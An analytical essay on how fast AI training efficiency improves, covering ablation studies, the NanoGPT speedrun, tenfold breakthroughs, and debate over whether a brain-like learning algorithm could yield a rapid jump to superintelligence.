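The high estimates are based on few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. MIRI's estimate has a milder form of the same problem. A reader of the post objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. The lower estimates are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues assumed that all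 developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models use fairly similar algorithms. Ho thinks better data is part of the explanation. Beren Millidge argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he noted signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

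Patel and Han measured the effects of newer training text and newer model recipes separately. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes gave only about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two, so the gains overlapped. Patel and Han also warn that clean data may matter more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, which would hardly reflect some improvements, such as better programming data.

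### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Ho's other explanation is that some methods give larger gains on larger training runs. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to measure its contribution. They measured how much compute each version of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer's computation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing the older method SGD with AdamW, now the usual algorithm for updating parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. A different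 activation function gave a factor of 1.17, and the learning rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

The gains from individual components don't multiply together. When the researchers reverted four components at once to make a "retro" transformer, the modern transformer's measured gain over it was 1.33, whereas multiplying the four separate gains gives 3.55. They suspect that removing one component from a modern model does extra harm because the remaining components no longer suit the altered model.

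They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every token in its context. The total gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raised it to 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

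So they trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. The advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the later refinements gave about the same gain at every scale.

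The other gain that grew with scale came from Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters, with N growing as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the older advice would have wasted:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
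|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

They used DeepMind's original constants. With the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP falls from 3.7 to about 2.4.

At that amount of compute, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they arrive at this breakdown:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
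|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 that could come from data, tokenizers or ideas they didn't test. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 may be just 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total becomes 485 or 35,860. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. The conclusion that the transformer matters most is better supported than the figure of 352, because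 other estimates of its advantage around 2017 also fall between 20 and 60.

### A twofold gain that grows

Suppose somebody invents a method that improves on today's as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, in the sense that the exponents are again 0.093 and 0.067. To match a run of the new method with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C shows that the gain grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.4. If the gain is 2 at 10^18 FLOP, it changes like this:

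| Compute used by the new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.3 |
| 10^18 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 12 |
| 10^22 | 71 |
| 10^24 | 430 |
| 10^26 | 2,500 |

A researcher who tested this method with 10^16 FLOP would find it needed three times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it. Even at 10^18 FLOP, they might attribute a twofold gain to careless tuning of the old method. Something like this may have happened with Chinchilla rebalancing, which offered little gain at 10^20 FLOP, and finding the mistake took many expensive runs.

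If the inventors persist, the benefit arrives gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gain would grow by a factor of 1.9 each year and take more than eight years to get from 2 to 430. Someone comparing each year's best model with the old method would see steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the first year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers.

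This gradual growth depends on people finding the method while training runs are still small. A developer who found it today and already had 10^26 FLOP of compute would get the whole factor of 2,500 at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such ideas are hard to overlook for that long. If nobody had invented the transformer by now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold with modern amounts of compute, and somebody would notice. This argument is convincing for variations that researchers already try at medium scale, but less so for a completely different learning algorithm, because few people would use 10^22 FLOP to test something that had failed every small test.

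It's also unclear how many improvements yield gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increases with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 for 10^20 FLOP. Among newer proposals, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes whose advantage over ordinary transformers grows with scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 1.13 to 1.29, with no trend across four scales.

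### GPT-2 for $73

Training gets cheaper both because methods improve and because chips get cheaper. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Training took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By these figures, the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

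Steven Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Source | Gain over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.3 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Total | 600 | 2.5 |

Only the hardware figure has an independent basis. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and give the right total. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a hardware gain of about 11 times, but it uses Nvidia's peak speed for the H100 on sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero. Ordinary training runs at no more than half that speed, which reduces the gain to 5.5 times, close to Byrnes's number. Better methods of all kinds then account for a factor of about 100, or 1.9 a year.

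Part of the apparent gain from better data comes from repeating data less. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of web pages many times over, for a total of perhaps 100 billion tokens. In 2024, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of fresh educational text. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have avoided much of the waste from this repetition in 2019 by gathering more of the same kind of text, and that higher quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

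### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Its full history is public, so it shows the individual steps of improvement better than any other source. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026).

That is a 31-fold gain, and the average record improved on the previous one by less than 5 percent. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to fairly simple changes, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new software library, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. One library for computing attention made training 30 percent faster. The most important original idea was the Muon algorithm, which developers now use to train large models such as Kimi K2.

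Most of the early records applied techniques that other researchers had already published, so the contest's early gains reflected several years of work. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the whole period since GPT-2 and gets a factor of 1.6 a year, nearly all of it from doing less arithmetic. The main innovations gave similar but slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

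Progress has been uneven even with such small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by a fifth. Further improvements can take a lot of searching. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that AI agents had done about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2 percent cut.

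An idea that works only at large scale would never set a record in the contest. The contest also favours tricks that suit its one model. Its records are therefore good evidence that small gains add up, but not that large gains are rare.

### Which gains need large compute?

Byrnes believes that, leaving aside the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. His estimate allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2 for ideas they left out. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, software that gets more out of each chip, methods for handling long contexts, and changes, such as reasoning training, that he doesn't think can be measured as efficiency gains. He stresses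 that the gains from chip software are limited, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip.

One commenter on an earlier version objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and said that Muon alone improves efficiency by a factor of about 2. Gundlach answered that his team was explaining progress up to 2023, before Muon and several of the others existed. The commenter also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on one language test with about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains this difference. Developers evidently have know-how about data or training that never appears in a list of named inventions.

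Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, sorts algorithmic advances by whether their gains depend on large amounts of compute. His team tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale, including a faster way to compute attention, together gave a gain of 3.5. Other advances help small models little or even harm them. The most important of these is the transformer, which he credits with a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Multi-query attention is another. It saves memory, which hardly mattered for the small models it was tested on in 2019 but became important as models grew. Josephson suggests that advances that depend on scale account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, but his team ran experiments at only one model size and he relied on the literature for the rest.

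Byrnes and Josephson agree that the transformer was worth more than everything else combined, but draw different lessons from this. Josephson concludes that an AI system trying to speed up AI research would need a lot of compute to find the next big idea. Byrnes thinks people quickly get close to the best any one approach allows, so the next big gain would come from changing the approach.

### How often has one idea given a tenfold gain?

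Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and "every once in a while very large ones" of about 10. He didn't say what the large ones were. The public record has few candidates:

| Idea | Reported gain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, for translation | 61 over a 2014 system, 9 over a 2016 one | The larger figure covers three years of progress |
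| Chinchilla rebalancing | 2.4 to 3.7 in 2023 | Exceeds 10 only on larger runs |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 to 20 | Studies disagree |
| Reasoning training | about 10 | Answers take much more compute |
| Distillation of DistilBERT | 30 to 40 | Leaves out the compute for the teacher |

Only the transformer clearly counts as a tenfold gain, and even it was initially only a ninefold improvement over the previous year's best translation system. The gain became much larger only as developers scaled it up. Including reasoning training, and mixture-of-experts on the more favourable estimates, there have been three such gains in about 14 years. Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data hardly counts, because developers had changed their practice by the time runs were large enough for it to be worth a factor of ten. Even a 2.5-fold gain is unusually large for one method. Peng, Gigant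 and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, cut the total training time of a 10-billion-parameter model by that factor by having it predict merged groups of tokens for the first part of training, but this used twice as much text.

The count could be too low, since the leading companies have published little about their methods in recent years. It is also low compared with other software, where a single change can make a program thousands of times faster. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* mentions a Facebook algorithm for measuring how close friends are, whose running time grew with the fourth power of the number of friends. A better version's running time grew with the square, making it 250,000 times faster for someone with 500 friends. According to the essay, deep learning achieved its 44-fold gain on AlexNet without any breakthrough of this kind.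 The transformer's better exponent is a mild example of such a breakthrough, since its advantage also grows with the size of the problem.

A tenfold gain would also be too small to count as a jump today. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about ten months of ordinary progress. Two years of progress would be a 225-fold gain. No idea on record gave a gain that large when it was new, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer didn't reach it until about 2023.

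## Is a far more efficient learning algorithm waiting to be found?

Recorded efficiency gains came mostly from improving neural networks that already worked, so they don't rule out a much better algorithm of a different kind. The main reason to think one exists is the human brain, which learns from little data and, on most estimates, uses less compute in 30 years than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Steven Byrnes expects someone to work out how the brain does this, and superintelligence to follow within about two years. Many of his critics accept that better algorithms exist but doubt that the first working version would need so little compute or be so complete.

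### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The argument doesn't depend on this uniformity, because the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution also changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

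Nobody has reproduced this algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A complete and correct theory would be easy to recognise, since programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and does science, whereas existing simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that at least one important learning algorithm is still unknown, despite decades of work and billions of dollars in spending.

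He guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to train an AI that uses it and to run that AI at a person's level of ability and speed. Training from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten Nvidia H100 chips and to reach adult level in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed would take a little over three weeks to do that many operations, so his figures roughly agree.

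Byrnes's most unusual premise is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the new method's first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates that the same progress will take millions of person-years.

His explanation is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. An algorithm that can reach human level that way can probably keep improving with more training. Its developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. If they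 got stuck on a detail, they could turn to some 100,000 papers about the brain, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

He therefore expects the method to go from obscurity to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, possibly in a single training run. Until then it would look like a niche research topic, which is partly why he expects little from rules aimed at large data centres. In 2025 he estimated that the discovery was "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

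Byrnes has since looked into how language models improved and says he stands by the essay. In July 2026 he added a response to the idea that AI advances through many small refinements. He argues that, to the extent this is true of language models, it results from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from language models, but it isn't evidence that a brain-like algorithm would improve in fewer steps.

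### How much computing does a brain do?

Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his own views about which computations the brain performs. A more common method is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which receives perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed such estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the same figure. They count 30 years of learning as a billion seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP.

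| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4's training | Time on ten H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | a 2,000th | 12 days |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | a 200th | 4 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | a 20th | 3 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much | 300 years |

A thousandth of GPT-4's compute corresponds to a brain that does 2 × 10^13 operations a second, near the bottom of the range. If the brain does 10^15, a hobbyist with ten chips would need three years, and a company with 10,000 chips would need little more than a day, if the work could be divided among that many. So Byrnes's claim that a small group could do this in a basement requires a low estimate of the brain's computing. The weaker claim that large companies already own enough chips holds for almost any estimate in the range.

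Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A gaming GPU has at most about 32 gigabytes, enough for 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the brain has at least 1,500 times as many synapses. Byrnes's estimate therefore works only if an AI can do without a separate parameter for most of those synapses. One commenter on his essay argued that the brain's main strength is moving signals between distant neurons, and that matching it would take 5,000 GPUs. The commenter got that figure from an AI model and hadn't checked it, but moving data does limit many programs more than arithmetic does.

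All these figures leave out the compute needed to find the algorithm. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that evolution's whole search took about 10^41 FLOP. Researchers should need far less, since they can reason about what to try and can study existing brains, but nobody knows how much less.

### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that technologies with many well-funded competitors rarely advance in sudden leaps. By that reasoning, if a much better way to build AI existed, one of those competitors should already have found it, or at least a weak version of it. Byrnes concedes that overlooked breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Nobody was spending billions to find the first three.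 The chain reaction is a better comparison, because physicists couldn't have produced one before they understood the nucleus, and AI researchers may lack some equally basic knowledge about learning.

Researchers may also not have found such an algorithm yet because experiments were too expensive. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human brain's computation over a lifetime by the commenter's estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Few researchers could previously afford to try new ideas at that scale, so their past failures are weaker evidence against such an algorithm than they seem. The commenter gave a 20 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade even if progress in language models stalled.

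Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2025 it was still unproved, despite a million-dollar prize. He took this as evidence that the problem was hard, but not that the proof had to be complicated, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

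This supports part of Byrnes's analogy. Generations of mathematicians failed for 167 years to find a proof that was possible, so a long and well-rewarded search can miss something that exists.

But the proof is a poor example of a simple idea that everyone overlooked. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Somebody may yet find a short proof. But if the brain's algorithm is like the current proof, reaching it will take many intermediate discoveries, which other researchers could see and use.

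The proof is also relevant to who will find the new algorithm. Some people expect AI systems to discover it, which would make the discovery one more step in a process already under way. Byrnes replied in 2025 that language models would remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming library. That is harder to believe now. Alpöge guided the work for months but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

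Decades of failure by human researchers are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be about how long the brain's algorithm will remain undiscovered. Still, a learning algorithm may be harder for AI to find than a proof. A computer can check a proof step by step, whereas a new training method may need a long, expensive run before anyone can tell whether it works.

Byrnes also replies that it hardly matters who discovers the algorithm, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. But who discovers it does affect how prepared the world would be. If a language model is good enough to find the algorithm, its developers already have a very capable AI system, which could also help them with safety research.

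A related objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any other method matters. Byrnes thinks they never will, however developers train them, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. As an example of something they can't do, he gives founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. A proof produced with months of expert guidance doesn't meet that standard.

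Progress in language models also changes what his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would mean. He starts counting when the new method does something impressive that language models can't. The better language models get, the later that moment comes in the new method's development, and the less work remains. His estimate becomes easier to believe, but the jump it describes gets smaller, because the world would already have AI nearly as good.

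### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, gave the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to find an inefficient version of the new method first and make up for its weaknesses with huge amounts of compute. They might also combine it with language models, so that its benefits blend into the existing trend. He thinks somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and will do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

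Byrnes asked what could slow progress once the new method worked at all, and Greenblatt answered that the search for efficiency could. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. He doesn't think a simple core would make this quick, because someone could explain the core of today's language models in 30 pages, yet developing them took many years.

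Greenblatt also quantified the comparison with Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat better than the best, with less than a threefold increase in compute. This overstates the rate of progress, because a model partway through training is usually weaker than one designed for that smaller amount of compute. Allowing for this, he estimates that ten times the compute raised playing strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations of the human range. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

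For AI that matches top people in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. The same improvement would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. A company couldn't buy that much overnight, though better algorithms could make up part of the increase.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether imitation could help the new method. Byrnes argues that a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, while a language model learns to say it in the same situation, and that adding this habit to a brain-like AI would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt answers that imitation already teaches language models to do more than repeat, since training on random code makes them better at many other things.

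Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, which played quite well before a better method overtook them. Greenblatt replied that this comparison favours his view, because it implies that language models will first do a substantial part of human work, and that the new method will then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

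Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations, perhaps 20, that each help on their own. Developers who had found only a few would have an AI that was weak or very expensive, and finding the rest could take a long time. Someone else pointed out that copying a machine is different from inventing it. Engineers improved the steam engine bit by bit, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

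If researchers improve learning algorithms by trial and error, the history of the field supports Greenblatt's view. Even the transformer, the largest single advance on record, began with a fairly small advantage. Reverse-engineering a brain has no precedent and could go differently.

### Have researchers already found most of it?

Some people think deep learning already uses the brain's important ideas. One commenter on Byrnes's essay cites Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI and has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that researchers have invented several alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, which match it without clearly beating it. Perhaps all these networks are near the same limit, but that limit could come from the training method they share.

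Gwern Branwen makes a similar case in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026). AI researchers train networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. Scientists have proposed many learning rules that are closer to how neurons might work, but none has outperformed backpropagation. The human brain also looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain with no special mechanism. If biology had a far better algorithm, we would expect copying biology to have helped more. Byrnes would answer that nobody has yet copied the important part of biology.

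In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell argues that an AI that matched the brain would have little room for a sudden leap beyond it. In a mature technology, he says, engineers can't improve one quality without giving up some of another. Designers of young technologies can make gains with almost no such trade-offs for a while, as chipmakers did for decades. Cannell believes evolution has already brought the brain close to the practical limits, so an AI that matched it would already have made most of the possible gains.

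An efficient brain does little to rule out a leap up to human level. Progress beyond that level could still be fast, because developers can add hardware. One reader accepted, for the sake of argument, that there was no room left for better hardware or software, and still expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI. The brain's trade-offs also reflect an animal's constraints, such as running on about 20 watts and fitting through a birth canal, which don't apply to a data centre.

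The known ways of learning from much less text take more compute, about 30 to 80 times as much for a tenfold saving in data. So far, this trade-off counts against Byrnes. The brain may make a similar one. At 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 3 × 10^15 operations for every token of language that a person takes in by the age of 18, roughly 7,000 times as many as DeepMind used per token to train Chinchilla. Even at Byrnes's lower figure, the ratio is about 140. Most of this computation has nothing to do with language, but the brain still isn't an example of learning from little data with little computation per word, since its total computation is modest because it takes in so few words.

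### Catapulting

Branwen proposes that developers could keep ordinary neural networks but train them differently. A language model can memorise a page after seeing it once but still make baffling mistakes, while people forget nearly everything they read but can apply what they learned to unfamiliar problems. He suspects that memorising gets in the way of understanding, because a network quickly settles on a mixture of stored facts and shortcuts that works for familiar inputs, and ordinary training then does little to push it towards the underlying rule.

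The idea comes partly from an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on a simple arithmetic problem until it gets every training example right but almost every new example wrong. If they keep training long enough, the network sometimes starts to get the new examples right too, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay makes this more likely by making memorised answers harder to maintain.

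To get the same effect in a language model, Branwen would use a network with over 10 trillion and possibly over 100 trillion parameters, all active for every token. It would learn from only about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high to throw ("catapult") the model out of its current solution, then fall so that the model could settle into another.

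One pass over that text with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so GPT-4's training compute would be enough for around 250 passes. A large company could afford that much compute, but just storing the parameters at 16 bits each would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s.

According to the proposal, such a model would look bad for most of its training. Its error would shoot up in every cycle before reaching a new low, while its performance on truly new problems barely changed. Then many skills would appear at about the same time. Even the finished model would have memorized little trivia and might do worse than existing models on common tests. Branwen thinks nobody has found the method because researchers who saw such results would suspect a bug and stop the run, and because few have wanted to train models so large for their data since the Chinchilla results.

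Branwen suggests some cheap tests. In arithmetic, researchers could set aside the hardest 0.1 percent of problems and see whether, as compute grows, errors on them fall faster with catapulting than with normal training. The catapulted models might be worse on average at first, so the rate of improvement would matter more than the score. Researchers could then inspect the network to see whether it had learned a real arithmetic procedure. For images, they could check whether a small classifier became resistant to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool it. Some versions of this test would need only one GPU. Branwen knows of hardly any other theory that predicts success from an odd learning-rate schedule alone.

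Existing results slightly support the idea. Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun contestants also got the most from limited text by using large models and strong weight decay. But their reported improvements were gradual, and Slowrun's individual models had about 18 parameters per training token, compared with nearly a million in Branwen's proposal. Parts of his essay also date from 2024, when clumsy arithmetic was better evidence that language models couldn't learn general methods. That evidence is weaker now that a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

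If Branwen is right, Greenblatt's weaker version might exist without anyone recognising it, because it would look like a failed experiment. Hardware would limit the jump, though. Each training step depends on the one before, so adding GPUs would hardly speed up the run. He expects the method to favour unusual chips that complete a single step very quickly, and most companies don't own many of those.

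### How much room is left?

There must be some limit to how efficient AI can become. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude in its summary and about 12 in its main text. The derivation in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) supports 12. It assumes that training the first AI to match top experts will take 10^29 FLOP. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of 5 orders of magnitude. Improvements beyond the brain's efficiency would add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

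Davidson and Houlden estimate the second part by listing ways in which human learning falls short of the ideal:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
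| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The product of these gains is between 7,000 and 90 trillion, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap. They also assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP and allow for more uncertainty about the brain, which brings their total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They describe much of this as guesswork and acknowledge that the gains would be far larger than any in the historical record.

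The largest item in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to the brain, which has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data. If the rule applies to brains at all, the way to save compute is to train a smaller brain on much more data. That would sacrifice the ability to learn from few examples, which is what makes the brain attractive.

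Only three of the seven items are about the algorithm itself: the learning procedure, the brain's physical constraints, and the differences between people. Together they come to a factor of 27 to 30,000. Better data and coordination account for the rest, and developers could make many of those gains gradually without a new theory of learning.

The estimates also describe how much more AI could do with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden think there may be much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed ability, because any human-level system has to do some minimum amount of computing to learn. Twelve orders of magnitude of room for improvement therefore don't imply that anyone could train a human-level AI with a trillionth of today's compute. Whether Byrnes's gaming GPU would be enough depends on that minimum, which nobody has estimated with any confidence.

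## What would a large efficiency gain do on existing hardware?

A hundredfold gain in training efficiency would give a developer about 20 months of ordinary progress without new chips. Most of that progress would arrive over a few months, because the developer would first have to test the method and train a new model with it. Whether the gain then led to others would depend on how much AI research AI systems could do and how quickly that research got harder.

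### Ability, copies and learning

The effect depends on what the new method saves. With better compute efficiency, a developer can train a stronger model on the same chips, or an equally strong one sooner. Better parameter efficiency reduces the compute needed to run the model. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so if an equally capable model needs only a tenth of the parameters, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, or a smaller number of copies that each run faster. Extra copies help with work that can be divided up, and extra speed helps when each step depends on the one before.

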